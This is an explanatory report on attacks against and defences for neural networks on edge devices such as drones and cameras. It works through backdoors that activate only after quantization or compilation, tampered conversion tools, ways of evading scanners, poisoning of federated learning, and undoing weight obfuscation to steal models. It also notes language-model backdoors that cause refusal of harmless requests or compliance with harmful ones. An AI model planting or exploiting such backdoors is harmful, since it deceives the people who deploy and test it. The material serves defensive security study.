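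An answer after 0.26 seconds would still be too late for the drone approaching the tree at 10 metres per second. But if the drone measured its delay and slowed to 9.7 metres per second beforehand, it would stop in time.

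## Can a model be corrupted before it reaches the device?

An attacker can corrupt a network before the manufacturer installs it, and the manufacturer's usual tests may not reveal the change. In laboratory tests, some networks ignored an attacker's trigger in their original form but responded to it almost every time after an ordinary conversion to 8 bits. Attackers can also target networks that many devices train together, but the evidence on drones comes from simulations and bench tests.

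### How a manufacturer obtains a network

A camera maker can usually download public weights instead of training a network from scratch. It can retrain them on pictures from an outside supplier, or hire a contractor to do so. It then converts the network with free tools or an online service and sends it to customers' cameras through an update server. Anyone who controls one of these steps may be able to alter the network in every camera.

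Attackers target the software used to build models. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization*, cite a supply-chain attack that affected more than 170,000 Python users and an intern at ByteDance who allegedly planted malicious code in the company's AI training system. Neither case, as the paper describes it, involved a backdoor in a neural network.

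Tampered software can also make a weak attack succeed. In *(A)iSpy* (2026), such software amplified the effect of a few altered training images on a classifier, raising the attack's success rate from near zero to over 97%.

### A trigger in the training data

Data poisoning, which means altering the examples a network learns from, is a common way to plant a backdoor. Researchers have studied it since the 2017 paper *BadNets*. In *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks*, Ma, Qiu and colleagues (2021) put a white square in the corner of some CIFAR-10 photographs and labelled them all "airplane". They report that altering 500 of the 50,000 images is enough to plant a backdoor.

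Suppose the network learns an internal value that is 1 when the square is present and 0 otherwise, and adds 10 times that value to the airplane score. An ordinary photograph of a ship scores 8 for "ship" and 2 for "airplane". Adding the square raises the airplane score to 12, so the network labels the ship an airplane. The extra term is 0 in ordinary photographs, so testing on them reveals nothing wrong. Outdoors, the attacker would have to show the camera the same pattern, and distance and lighting would cause the same problems as they do for any printed patch.

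Hommes and colleagues describe backdoors that respond to a fault in the chip rather than to anything in the image, so a tester could try any number of images without activating them.

### Backdoors that appear after conversion

A more elaborate backdoor stays dormant until the manufacturer quantizes the network. Suppose the white square sets 100 inputs to the airplane score to 1, and those inputs are 0 in ordinary photographs. Half of their weights are 0.011 and half are −0.009. In full precision, the square adds

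50 × 0.011 + 50 × (−0.009) = 0.1

to the airplane score. With a quantization step of 0.02, the weight 0.011 rounds to 0.02 and −0.009 rounds to 0. After conversion, the square adds

50 × 0.02 + 50 × 0 = 1.0

If "ship" leads by 0.5, the original network outputs "ship", but the converted one outputs "airplane". Each weight has moved by less than half a step, as in any normal conversion.

Researchers published the first demonstrations in 2021. One, *Qu-ANTI-zation*, used rounding errors to cause misclassifications the attacker chose, according to *Quantization as a Malicious Task* (2026). Ma and colleagues showed the same weakness in two toolkits that manufacturers use for edge devices, TensorFlow Lite and PyTorch Mobile. They trained a backdoored network, then retrained it to ignore the trigger in full precision while keeping its rounded weights the same.

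They tested three network designs on three image tasks. Before conversion with TensorFlow Lite, the trigger produced the attacker's answer in at most about 1% of cases, a rate that ordinary mistakes can explain. After conversion, it worked in 98.8% to 100% of cases. Accuracy on ordinary images stayed close to that of clean networks. The researchers ran these tests on a PC, but the weakness lies in the stored integers, which a device would use too. Google's TensorFlow Lite team confirmed that changing its software could not fix the problem, because the cause is post-training quantization in general.

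Ma and colleagues give several reasons why a buyer would test only the original. Most scanners expect floating-point numbers, and testing the original once seems to take less work than testing every converted version. The 8-bit version took about six seconds per image on their PC, so 10,000 test images would take about 17 hours. On the device itself, each image takes a quarter of a second, so the same test takes about 42 minutes.

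Language models have the same weakness. *ReQOR* (2026) describes backdoors that need no trigger, because quantization alone makes the model refuse harmless requests or fulfil harmful ones. A tester who asks the right kind of question should find these in the converted model more easily than backdoors triggered by a secret pattern. *AGENTQ* (2026) tests attacks on models that call other software. After 4-bit conversion, a backdoored model made the correct call only 73% as often as the unaltered model. A tester might notice that loss without finding the backdoor.

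### Tampered converters and ordinary compilers

Chen, Zhang and colleagues left the original network clean and tampered with the conversion tool. Their tool rounds some weights up or down so that the rounding errors add up to a backdoor. The paper's summary reports nearly 100% success in most cases, which fits 4-bit networks better than the 8-bit ones that most devices use. In an 8-bit ResNet-18, the trigger worked on only 35.1% of CIFAR-10 images. On a harder task, it worked on 95.3%, but ordinary accuracy fell from 53.4% to 20.5%, a drop that any accuracy test would catch. Vision transformers, a newer and usually larger design, were more vulnerable. At 8 bits, the trigger worked at least 98% of the time and accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point.

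Even an unmodified compiler can activate a dormant backdoor. Compilers rearrange floating-point calculations to save time, which slightly changes how the results round. In *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (2025), Chen, Peng and colleagues designed networks in which these rounding differences change the answer when the input contains a trigger. Compiling with TensorRT, which is also used to run networks on Nvidia's Jetson boards, raised the trigger's success rate from 10.7%, about chance, to 100%. The tests ran on a server processor and a workstation graphics card, not a Jetson. Integers add up to the same total in any order, so a network that uses 8-bit integers on a microcontroller should be much less exposed.

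The table gives the range of results for image classifiers.

| Study | What the attacker alters | Trigger works before conversion | Trigger works after conversion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ma and colleagues, TensorFlow Lite | Original network | 0.2–1.0% | 98.8–100% |
| Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 8-bit | Conversion tool | 0.04–30.9% | 35.1–99.9% |
| Chen, Peng and colleagues, three main compilers | Original network | 0.6–10.8% | 96.6–100% |

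Chen, Peng and colleagues also examined 100 popular public networks and, in 31 of them, found patterns that changed the answer after compilation. Nobody had planted these patterns. The researchers found them by searching for images on which the top two scores almost tied, so the patterns are weak evidence of a practical danger.

### Signatures and comparisons with the original

A digital signature lets a manufacturer check who released a network and whether anyone has changed it since. It would catch a file that someone replaced on a download site, but not a backdoor that was already in the file when the publisher signed it, whether or not the publisher knew. Some formats leave this check to the manufacturer. According to *ShadowLogic* (2025), the documentation for ONNX Runtime, a common program for running networks, describes no built-in way to verify or sign a model file.

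A compromised compiler can also add a backdoor that reading the source files won't reveal. *Architectural Backdoors in Deep Learning* (2025) describes ImpNet, an attack in which the compiler adds a hidden branch. A manufacturer could compile the network on two independent systems and compare the results. This might expose one tampered compiler, but not a dormant backdoor that both compilers activate.

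Chen, Zhang and colleagues suggest comparing the converted weights with the originals. A weight that has moved by more than half a step is suspicious. However, some legitimate tools also round weights away from the nearest step to improve accuracy, which would cause false alarms. The comparison would also miss the dormant backdoor of Ma and colleagues, because its weights round normally.

Comparing the original network's answers with the compiled network's can also miss a backdoor, because the tester doesn't know what trigger would make them disagree. In Chen, Peng and colleagues' tests, the two networks agreed on at least 99.9% of ordinary images. *Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) recommends such comparisons for language models but leaves building and testing a detector to future work.

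Cherappa and colleagues recommend testing a network's robustness at the precision the device will use. The test should also use the same software and chip as the device, because a backdoor can depend on them. Chen, Peng and colleagues made one backdoor that worked 99.8% of the time with one combination of compiler and processor, but no more often than chance with five others. *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026) reports backdoors that depend on which graphics processor runs the network.

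### Scanning for the trigger

Neural Cleanse, a widely used scanner, looks for the smallest trigger pattern for each category and flags the model if one category needs a much smaller pattern than the rest.

*Quantization Blindspots* (Pandey and Ye, 2025) tested five scanners on two backdoored networks. Neural Cleanse found the backdoor in both full-precision versions, and the other four found neither. All five failed on the 8-bit versions, although the trigger still worked more than 99% of the time.

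This result probably reflects a failed search more than a well-hidden backdoor. On the converted CIFAR-10 network, Neural Cleanse returned a pattern of the same size for every category, which suggests that rounding had removed the gradient its search relies on. When Ma and colleagues imitated 8-bit arithmetic with ordinary decimal numbers, Neural Cleanse flagged four of their nine converted networks. Pandey and Ye's conversion method also normally leaves convolutions in full precision, so their test may not represent a fully quantized network.

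One recommendation is to scan a network before conversion, which helps against ordinary backdoors but misses dormant ones. A manufacturer should scan both the original and the converted network, using an imitation of the converted one that lets the scanner calculate gradients. An attacker who expects the scan can still evade it. The scanner Neural Cleanse flagged seven of nine networks made with Chen, Zhang and colleagues' basic attack, but none of the 18 they made with two evasion methods.

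A defender can also disrupt the backdoor without looking for it. Ma and colleagues recommend adding small random changes to the original weights before conversion. In the example above, the weights lie only 0.001 from the point where they would round differently, so larger random changes would make many of them round the other way, and the square's effect would fall back towards 0.1. This wouldn't remove an ordinary backdoor, which doesn't depend on rounding.

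Quantizing a model does not reliably remove backdoors. *TrojanMaxxing* (2026) reports on vision-language models whose weights AI agents had edited to add backdoors. After quantization, some of the backdoors still worked, and other models became useless on ordinary inputs.

### When devices train a network together

In federated learning, devices keep training the network after the manufacturer has sold them. *Edge Learning for 6G-enabled Internet of Things* (Ferrag, Friha and colleagues, 2023) describes how a server sends the current network to many devices, each device trains it on its own data, and the server averages the updates they return. The raw data stay private, but every device can influence the network that all the others receive.

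Take ten devices and one weight. Nine honest devices each want to raise it by 0.02, and a hostile one wants to lower it by 0.3. In a plain average, the hostile device moves the weight only slightly:

(9 × 0.02 − 0.3) / 10 = −0.012

If it multiplies its update by ten, the result is

(9 × 0.02 − 3) / 10 = −0.282

One device in ten has now obtained almost the whole change it wanted.

Robust averaging limits such influence. If the server takes the median of the updates, the weight rises by 0.02, as the honest devices intended. If it limits each update to between −0.05 and 0.05 and then averages them, the weight rises by 0.013.

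These rules work less well when honest devices collect different data. Suppose three of the nine honest cameras are in snowy places and their updates would raise the weight by 0.3, while updates from the other six would still raise it by 0.02. The median remains 0.02, so the network doesn't learn about snow. A looser rule would accept the snowy cameras' updates, but also a hostile update of similar size.

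*Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (2026), a survey, also finds this problem in experiments. It cites tests on CIFAR-10 in which 25% of the devices were hostile and the server limited how much each update could shift the average. The survey concludes that this method can lose much of its accuracy when attackers poison the training and data differ from one honest device to another. Using the median instead of the average fails completely once most devices are hostile, and a hostile minority can still send many small updates that look normal.

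### Federated learning on drone hardware

In *Chained Attacks on Drone-Based Federated Learning*, Sabo, Alkharsh and colleagues (2026) used ten Raspberry Pis and, separately, seven Jetson boards as stand-ins for drones. They repeatedly forced some boards off the wireless network during training, up to 80% of the Raspberry Pis or 60% of the Jetsons at once. No board sent a false update. The table shows the neural network's final accuracy on CIFAR-10.

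| Boards | Data on each board | No attack | With disconnections |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Raspberry Pi | Similar | 57.0% | 49.8% |
| Raspberry Pi | Different | 55.4% | 39.6% |
| Jetson | Similar | 73.4% | 71.1% |
| Jetson | Different | 76.3% | 68.4% |

The losses were larger when the boards had different data, because a missing board took away examples that the others lacked. The smallest loss may be due to chance. Without an attack, the Jetsons unexpectedly did nearly three points better with different data than with similar data, which suggests that results vary between runs.

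Robust averaging can't replace updates that never arrive. Protecting the wireless network's control messages should block this method of disconnection, but the researchers had left that protection off. They also found that an impostor with a disconnected board's secret key could take the board's place, even though the connection was encrypted, because the server checked the key but not which machine was using it.

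*When Agentic AI Meets Integrated Sensing and Communication* (2026) reviews several defences for drones. One accepts updates only from drones that meet trust conditions, and another divides drones into groups to contain the damage. However, grouping gives a hostile drone more influence over its neighbours, because one drone among 20 is 5% of the whole but 20% of a group of five.

### False reports within a group of drones

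Drones that share observations can mislead one another without changing any neural network. In *Sybil-Resilient Multi-Drone Exploration of Indoor and Confined Spaces* (2026), one compromised drone sends radio messages from teammates that don't exist. The messages claim that the space behind an opening has been explored, so the real drones don't go there. In a search for survivors, the team could miss a room. The compromised drone reports its own observations honestly, which helps it keep the others' trust. The study doesn't test a drone that sends false reports under its own identity.

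Road vehicles that combine their sensor data face a similar threat. *Don't Let One Lie Survive A Hundred Truths* (2026) considers a group member that hides a real object or reports one that doesn't exist. A false report about a single oncoming car can cause a crash while barely changing the group's average error, so a defence that scores members on their overall accuracy could miss the false report. Comparing reports object by object is more useful, but only where another member can see the same place.

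False reports about a drone's own condition can also harm the group. Yousefi, Bhattacharjee and Debroy, in *Intent-driven Data Falsification Attack on Collaborative IoT-Edge Environments*, simulated drones that share a server for object detection, using a Jetson TX2 as the drones' computer. The server gives each drone a share of its spare capacity in proportion to the battery charge the drone has used:

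share = battery used by this drone / battery used by all drones

If four drones have each used 40%, each gets a quarter. If two of them falsely claim 60%, each of those two gets 60 / 200 = 30%, and each honest drone gets 20%. The honest drones then have to do more of the work themselves.

In the simulations, drones that sent false reports saved up to 50% more energy, and attacks meant to harm other drones succeeded up to 61% of the time. Robust averaging would help little when half the group sends false reports, as in one of the main scenarios. The server could instead estimate each drone's battery use from its flight time, speed and workload. That would expose large discrepancies, but small ones could be mistaken for the effect of wind or an ageing battery.

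## Which protections fit a device's memory, power and time limits?

Secure boot, signed updates and a locked debug port work on almost any device and block several of the attacks described so far. Keeping the network secret while it runs is harder. Some larger chips can isolate a whole network while slowing it by only a few percent, but a microcontroller may have to leave part of it readable. None of these measures prevents a printed pattern or a false sensor reading from fooling the network, so a drone also needs a simple controller that can override it.

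### Secure boot and signed updates

Secure boot begins with a small program and the manufacturer's public key, both stored in memory that nobody can rewrite. The program checks the digital signature on the next piece of software and runs it only if the signature is valid. That software checks the piece after it, and so on up to the application. The check also covers the neural network's weights if they are part of the signed firmware. If the manufacturer stores them in a separate file, it has to add that file to the check.

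Secure boot stops someone who briefly holds a device from installing altered weights. But it checks the software only when the device starts, so it doesn't detect bits that flip afterward. It also doesn't detect a backdoor that was already in the network when the manufacturer signed it.

Signed updates extend the same check to new firmware, but old versions keep their valid signatures. If version 7 fixes a flaw that lets strangers run commands, an attacker could send the device a genuine copy of version 6 and then use the flaw. Rollback protection prevents this with a stored version number that can only go up. The device installs an update only if its signature is valid and its version is at least that number. The device should raise the number only after the new version has started successfully, so that it can still return to the last working version if the update is faulty.

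A device that can recover from a failed update needs room for two copies of its firmware. On a microcontroller with 1 MB of flash, each copy, including the neural network, must fit in less than 512 KB. Checking the update's signature takes little time. Kiri, De Oliveira Nunes and colleagues (2026) report that an operation in *VECODI*, a system for protecting networks on microcontrollers, takes 457 milliseconds. The operation seems to consist mostly of checking one signed message.

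### Encrypted models and remote attestation

Encryption stops an attacker who reads the flash chip from recovering the stored model, as long as the key stays inside the processor. Each unit should have its own key, because an attacker who extracts a shared key from one unit can decrypt the model from all of them.

The processor can't use encrypted weights directly, so it usually decrypts them into RAM. An encrypted model therefore takes up both flash and RAM, while an unencrypted one can run from flash. Kiri and colleagues' board took 77 milliseconds to check and decrypt 39.5 KB, and the time grew in proportion to the size. At that rate, the 84 KB animal-recognition network described earlier would need about 150 milliseconds at each start. Its decrypted copy would fill a third of its board's 256 KB of RAM. Some chips avoid the extra copy by decrypting flash as they read it.

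Once the weights are in RAM, anyone who controls the operating system can copy them. *THEMIS* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) extracted 19 of 21 encrypted models from Android apps by watching the apps run. An older method recovered seven of the 21, though it had failed on all ten encrypted models in Nayan and colleagues' tests. These researchers could change the software on their own phones. An attacker has fewer ways into a camera with secure boot and closed ports, although a flaw in its software could provide one.

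Remote attestation lets a device prove to a server what software it has installed. The server sends a random number. A protected part of the device calculates a short fingerprint of the software and the model, then signs the fingerprint and the number with a key that never leaves the chip. The server checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the approved version. Because the number is new each time, an attacker can't reuse an old answer.

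Attestation exposes a replaced model or outdated firmware, but Kiri and colleagues point out that it doesn't guarantee what the device computes afterwards. The server also has to act on a bad result, for example by ignoring the device's reports. *AttestLLM* (2025) notes that existing methods for attesting models suit networks with millions of weights and are hard to extend to language models with billions.

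### Why a whole network often doesn't fit

A trusted execution environment protects the weights while the network runs. On Arm processors, this is usually TrustZone, which divides the chip into a secure side and a normal side. The ordinary operating system runs on the normal side and can't read the secure side's memory.

Manufacturers give the secure side little memory because they designed it for keys and passwords. Moon, Kim and colleagues (2025) report in *ASGARD* that it typically has 10 to 32 MB on a phone-class chip, but one of the object detectors they tested needs more than 53 MB. The secure side of Kiri and colleagues' microcontroller has 64 KB of RAM, but their small test network takes up 76 KB.

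The accelerator is another problem because it usually belongs to the normal side, and its driver works only with the operating system there. *TEE-X* (2026) describes a system that runs vision networks inside TrustZone on the main processor, because using the graphics processor could expose the weights. Wang, Shi and colleagues (2025) propose a design for language models on phones in which the two sides take turns using the accelerator.

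Many designs therefore split the network. One approach protects only some layers. DarkneTZ, an early example, protects the layers that reveal most about the training data. The unprotected layers remain readable, as *Amulet* (2025) notes. Another approach sends the heavy multiplications to the accelerator with disguised weights and keeps simpler steps, such as ReLU, on the secure side.

TSQP, a design for 8-bit networks, keeps the scales on the secure side and leaves the integer calculations outside, according to Huang and colleagues' review of AI on phones. A thief could read the integers but would lack the scales that convert them to their real values. TSQP also changes the exposed weights so that they look less like the originals.

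### How attackers undo the disguise

A simple disguise multiplies each column of a layer's weights by a secret number c and shuffles the columns:

w′ = c × w

The accelerator calculates with w′, and the secure side divides the result by c and restores the order. *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection* (2026) describes ShadowNet as working this way.

Multiplying a column by c changes its length but not its direction (apart from reversing it if c is negative). This helps an attacker when the owner started from a public network, because further training often changes the weights only slightly. The attacker compares directions with the cosine:

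cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| × |v|)

The cosine between two columns is 1 when they point the same way, whatever their lengths. Suppose the public network has the columns (3, 4) and (4, −3). Training changes the first to (3.1, 3.9), and multiplying by a secret factor of 2.5 disguises it as (7.75, 9.75). The disguised column has a cosine of 0.9996 with the first public column and 0.03 with the second, so the attacker can tell that it came from the first. Dividing its length by that of the first public column gives an estimate of about 2.49 for the secret factor. Dividing the disguised column by this estimate gives (3.11, 3.91), which is very close to the private weights.

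In *Game of Arrows* (2025), Wang, Dong and colleagues used such similarities to attack protections designed for language models. They also proposed ArrowCloak, a defence that hides the directions by adding a mask to the weights. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) then broke ArrowCloak. The mask has a simple structure that all the columns share, so an attacker can estimate the mask, remove it and match the columns as before. The attack needs the public network and the disguised weights, but no queries or training data.

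A thief would have much less information to use in these attacks if the owner had trained the network from scratch, but few makers of small products do. A manufacturer that starts from a public network should assume that a thief can undo light obfuscation.

A different way of splitting the network may protect it better. *AegisGuard* (Wang, 2025) adds small trained modules to a network and protects those. An attacker's copy reached only about 39% accuracy, no better than against a fully protected network. Compared with earlier splits, the method cut delay by a factor of two to three and the use of protected memory by a factor of four.

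### Isolating the network with its accelerator

ASGARD runs the whole network in its own virtual machine, which has direct access to the accelerator, instead of splitting the network. A hypervisor, a small program that runs several operating systems on one chip, controls which memory each can reach. While the network is using the accelerator, the ordinary operating system can't read the network's memory or the accelerator's registers. The hypervisor resets the accelerator before anything else uses it, so no weights stay behind.

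Moon and colleagues built ASGARD on a Rockchip RK3588S without having to change Rockchip's own software. The chip runs Android and has a built-in accelerator. Secure boot checks the hypervisor, and the model's owner sends the model only after the virtual machine that will run it has proved its identity through attestation. The virtual machine then stores the model in encrypted form. It returns only the final label, which also blocks attacks that need the model's scores.

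Most of the delay comes from operations that the accelerator can't run. Each one interrupts the main processor, and the chip has to switch out of the protected machine and back. ASGARD reduces the switching by grouping these operations where the order of calculation allows.

| Network | Switches, before → after grouping | Added time before grouping | Added time after grouping |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
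| MobileNetV1 (images) | 1 → 1 | 1.39% | 1.39% |
| InceptionV3 (images) | 10 → 10 | 2.62% | 2.62% |
| SSD-MobileNetV1 (object detection) | 13 → 2 | 3.47% | −1.36% |
| SSD-InceptionV2 (object detection) | 18 → 10 | 2.11% | 0.85% |
| Lite Transformer encoder (text) | 26 → 16 | 15.16% | 6.07% |
| Lite Transformer decoder (text) | 38 → 20 | 33.88% | 3.26% |

The unprotected version apparently ran without the grouping, which would probably have sped it up too, so the negative figure doesn't mean that protection makes a network faster. The figures also leave out the time for sending data in and out of the virtual machine. Even so, ASGARD slows a network far less than disguising its weights does. In a separate test on MobileNetV1, ASGARD added 2.01% to the running time, while the researchers' imitation of ShadowNet took more than four times as long as ASGARD.

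In the tests, the virtual machine had 512 MB of RAM, an eighth of the memory on the smallest Jetson Orin module. The design also needs hardware that controls which memory the accelerator can reach. Moon and colleagues examined how to move the design to a phone with an Edge TPU but didn't build that version, and they report no test on a Jetson.

ASGARD protects only against malicious software. It doesn't encrypt RAM, so someone who connects probes to the memory chips could still read the weights, and it doesn't defend against attacks that measure power use or radio emissions. Arm has designed a successor to TrustZone that encrypts protected memory, but Moon and colleagues knew of no chip that had it when they wrote.

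### What microcontrollers can do

Many microcontrollers offer locked debug ports and secure boot. Newer ones, such as those with Arm's Cortex-M33 processor, also have a smaller version of TrustZone. The nRF52840 on the Arduino board has an older processor without it.

Running the network on the secure side takes memory, and a flaw in any of the code added there could expose the device's keys. The comparison version in the VECODI study needed 34,865 lines of code on the secure side, mostly a neural network library. VECODI needs 1,523 lines there and keeps the network itself in ordinary memory. The secure side keeps that memory locked except during inference, when it turns off interrupts so that no other program can run.

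In the main test, the researchers encrypted only the last three layers, about half of the 76 KB network, before installing it. Anyone could read the rest from flash. VECODI also works with a fully encrypted network. The decrypted copy would probably fit in the board's 192 KB of ordinary RAM if the intermediate values left enough space.

VECODI's added time of 0.83 milliseconds, or 0.07%, understates its full overhead because it excludes authenticating each request, which the comparison version also does. A signed proof of the result takes another 230 milliseconds, or about 20% of the 1.16 seconds that inference takes. The device also ignores interrupts for that whole time. A sensor can tolerate this, but a flight controller can't, because it corrects the motors hundreds of times a second.

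The proof shows that the approved program read the sensor and ran the approved network to the end, but it can't show that the scene was genuine. A camera pointed at a printed pattern that fools the network would still sign the wrong answer.

VECODI also limits how many inferences a user can run, which slows attempts to copy the model by querying it. If the limit is set at the 1,440 inferences a day that a sensor waking once a minute needs, the 50,000 queries in Huckelberry and colleagues' copying attack would take about 35 days. The limit is little use on a camera that processes several frames per second, because it would have to be far higher. Kiri and colleagues exclude attacks that use power measurements or deliberate hardware faults, and they ran only one test for each type of software attack.

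### Making compiled code harder to read

Obfuscation makes a program harder to understand without changing how it works, and it needs no special hardware. *Hardening Deep Neural Network Binaries against Reverse Engineering Attacks* (Zhong, Wu and colleagues, October 2025) reports that general obfuscation tools do little to protect neural networks. After four such tools had obfuscated six networks, an extended version of BTD, a tool for recovering networks from compiled code, still identified 98.5% of their operations.

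NeuroShield merges several operations into one function, changes the order of calculations, and adds fake operations. To place a fake operation, it finds the normal range of one value inside the network. For example, if that value lies between 1.5 and 2.5 on every training image, the program runs the real operation inside that range and a fake one outside it. BTD feeds random numbers into each function, so it usually runs the fake operation. NeuroShield cut the share of functions that BTD recovered to 3% for image networks and 47% for language networks.

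Inference took 7.8% to 36.1% longer on an Intel server, but the slowdown on an edge device could differ. The program's code, not counting the weights, grew by up to 202%. For the network with that increase, the extra code took about 0.5 MB, compared with 30 MB for the weights. Working memory grew by 3% to 42%, which matters more on a microcontroller. A network that uses 280 KB of a chip's 320 KB of memory would need 350 KB after a 25% increase and would no longer fit.

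An unusual but genuine input can also trigger a fake operation and produce a wrong answer. This happened for less than 0.1% of test images, but for 4% of inputs to a network that analyses proteins. The researchers recommend widening the ranges by about half. An attacker who knew the ranges might look for images that fall outside them.

Obfuscation probably protects a camera less than these tests suggest. Someone who owns a camera can point it at a street and record which operations run, although Zhong and colleagues argue that attackers rarely know what realistic inputs look like. Obfuscation also leaves the weights in the file and does not stop a thief from running the whole program unchanged.

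### Proving that a model was stolen

A watermark helps an owner recognise a stolen network but doesn't prevent the theft. THEMIS adds one to a finished model without retraining it. It calculates new weights so that the model gives images with a secret mark a label the owner chose. The owner can run marked images through a suspected copy and count how often that label appears. In Huang, Zhang and colleagues' tests, unmarked networks gave that label much less often than the 40% threshold.

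The tool watermarked models in 327 of 403 Android apps. This reduced accuracy by 3.5 to 12.8 percentage points with only artificial data, but by less than one point with the full set of images. A manufacturer has its own training data, so it should be able to keep the loss below one point. The watermark does not increase the running time.

However, this watermark is a backdoor that the owner plants. In one example, a traffic-sign app classified a marked stop sign as "go straight". Anyone who learned the secret mark could use it against every copy of the product, so the label it triggers should at least be harmless.

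The watermark survived three attempts to copy the network through queries. In *THEMIS*, Huang and colleagues didn't test removal by further training, because the models in apps are read-only. But their tool makes such models writable, and a determined thief might be able to do the same.

### A controller that overrules the network

An override controller limits the harm a wrong answer from the network can do, whereas the measures so far protect the software or the model. The network flies the drone as long as its commands stay within safe limits. When they don't, a short conventional program takes over and brakes, hovers or lands. Engineers call this a Simplex architecture or run-time assurance. The program is small enough to test thoroughly or even prove correct, which nobody can yet do for a large network's behaviour in every scene.

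Take a delivery drone that must stay at least 2 metres from any obstacle. The controller brakes as soon as the measured distance d satisfies

d ≤ d_min + v × t + v² / (2a)

where d_min is the minimum distance, v the speed towards the obstacle, t the reaction time and a the braking. At 8 metres per second, with a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and braking of 4 metres per second squared, the limit is 2 + 0.8 + 8 = 10.8 metres. At 3 metres per second it falls to 3.4 metres, so the drone can still enter narrow spaces slowly.

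This rule applies whether a printed pattern, a flipped bit or a backdoor caused the bad command. If the controller also takes over when no command arrives for a set time, the rule covers a slow or frozen neural network too. The rule should run on the flight controller so that an attacker who compromises the onboard computer can't switch it off.

A false distance defeats it. Suppose a striped wall makes a stereo camera report three times the true distance. The controller brakes when the camera reports 10.8 metres, but the wall is then only 3.6 metres away. The drone covers 0.8 metres before it reacts, brakes over the remaining 2.8 and hits the wall at

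√(8² − 2 × 4 × 2.8) ≈ 6.4 metres per second

Even a much smaller error is dangerous. The drone needs 8.8 metres to stop, so a reading more than 23% too high uses up the whole safety margin.

A second sensor that fails in a different way, such as lidar, restores the protection if the controller always uses the shorter of the two distances. The drone then brakes in time unless an attacker makes both readings too long. But an attacker who fools either sensor into reporting a false obstacle can stop the drone. Stopping is usually better than a crash, though a drone with a nearly empty battery can't wait for long.

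The fallback action has to work without the reading that failed. Climbing takes the drone away from someone with an umbrella or a net, but it isn't safe under trees. A pilot can take over only if the radio link works and there is enough time.

An override can't correct a mistake that stays within the limits it enforces. For example, it won't stop a drone from following the wrong person at a safe distance or delivering a parcel to an empty garden at the wrong address.

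### Costs compared

The table includes the main defences from earlier sections. The energy entries are estimates based on running time.

| Protection | Attacker's position | Memory | Time | Energy | Hardware needed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure boot, signed updates, rollback protection | On the network; holding the device | Room for a second copy of the firmware | About half a second per signature on a small chip | Small, apart from the radio | Permanent boot code and a counter |
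| Encrypted model | Holding the device | RAM for the decrypted copy | About 0.15 s per start for 84 KB | Small | Protected key |
| Remote attestation | On the network; holding the device | A few KB | About 0.2 s per signature | About 2 millijoules at 10 mW | Protected key |
| VECODI | On the same processor | 39 KB of RAM in the test | 0.83 ms, plus signatures | Small without signatures | TrustZone for microcontrollers |
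| ASGARD | On the same processor | 512 MB of RAM in the test | −1.4% to 6.1% | Probably similar to time | Hypervisor support; memory control for the accelerator |
| Obfuscation | Holding the device | 3–42% more working memory | 8–36% more | Probably similar to time | None |
| Watermark | Anyone who sells a stolen copy | None | None | None | None |
| Override controller with a second sensor | In view of the sensor; any attack that causes a dangerous command | A few KB | Well under 1 ms | Mostly the sensor's | Independent distance sensor |
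| Checksum of weights and biases | On the same processor; holding the device | A few KB for a copy of the biases | Under 1 ms for the biases of a small network | Very small | None |
| Adversarial training | In view of the sensor | None | None on the device | None, but lower accuracy | None |
| Switching between layer versions | Holding the device and measuring emissions | Model 4–330% larger | 2.6–5.1 times as long | Probably similar to time | None |

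### A battery sensor, a smart camera and a delivery drone

A battery-powered sensor that listens for worn bearings in a factory pump needs secure boot, signed updates with rollback protection and a locked debug port, none of which uses much power between updates. Encrypting the model is worthwhile if the training recordings were expensive to collect.

Attestation has to be occasional. Signing a result takes 230 milliseconds at 10 milliwatts, so if the once-a-minute sensor from the earlier battery example signed every result, its battery would last seven months instead of ten. Signing once a day would have almost no effect on battery life. Computing a checksum of the biases each time the sensor wakes takes less than a millisecond. Adversarial training is a low priority, because an attacker would have to disturb the pump itself to manipulate the sensor's input.

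A smart camera that can unlock a door has mains power and is within reach of strangers, so it should have the same basic protections and an encrypted model. If its chip supports a design like ASGARD, keeping the model away from other software on the camera is worth the few percent of added delay. On a microcontroller without such support, obfuscation could lengthen a 463-millisecond inference to as much as 630 milliseconds and would only slow down someone trying to steal the model.

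These measures don't stop someone from holding a printed picture in front of the lens. Adversarial training might help, but it made Costa and Pinto's person detector much less accurate on ordinary images, so the manufacturer should first measure the drop in accuracy on its own network. It is safer to let the network announce a visitor but require a code or a phone to open the door.

For a delivery drone, the override controller and a second distance sensor are the most important protections, because a mistake can injure someone. With the 100 watt-hour battery from the earlier example, a lidar that draws 10 watts would shorten a 25-minute flight by about a minute, not counting the effect of its weight. The drone also needs secure boot on both computers, signed radio commands and an attestation check before take-off. It should store its model in encrypted form, since a thief may capture the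 drone.

Switching between layer versions is harder to justify because it roughly tripled the running time of the largest network in Kurian and colleagues' tests. The extra delay gives the drone less time to steer around an obstacle. The override can keep the same distance limit if it reads the distance sensors directly, but if its braking depends on the network, the limit must increase by the distance the drone flies during the delay.

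## What does the law require of manufacturers?

European and British law already binds the makers of most connected products, but the EU's main security requirements don't apply until December 2027. American law restricts drones mainly by country of manufacture. No rule that applies to ordinary consumer drones clearly states what a maker must do if a printed pattern can fool the drone's neural network.

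### The EU's Cyber Resilience Act

The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) covers "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It also covers any of the manufacturer's remote services that the product needs to work, such as the server that lets someone control a doorbell camera from a phone. Its aviation exemption applies only to products certified under EU aviation law. Ordinary consumer drones don't need that certification, so the act should cover them.

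From 11 December 2027, a manufacturer must under the act assess a product's security risks and sell it without known exploitable vulnerabilities. The product must protect its programs, data and settings from unauthorised changes, and the manufacturer must distribute updates securely. The manufacturer must also fix vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter, and tell buyers before they pay when this support will end. An example of such a date is 1 December 2026, when DJI ended support for 11 products, including the Inspire 2 drone, according to No Film School's *DJI is Set to Officially End Support for These 11 Products* (2026).

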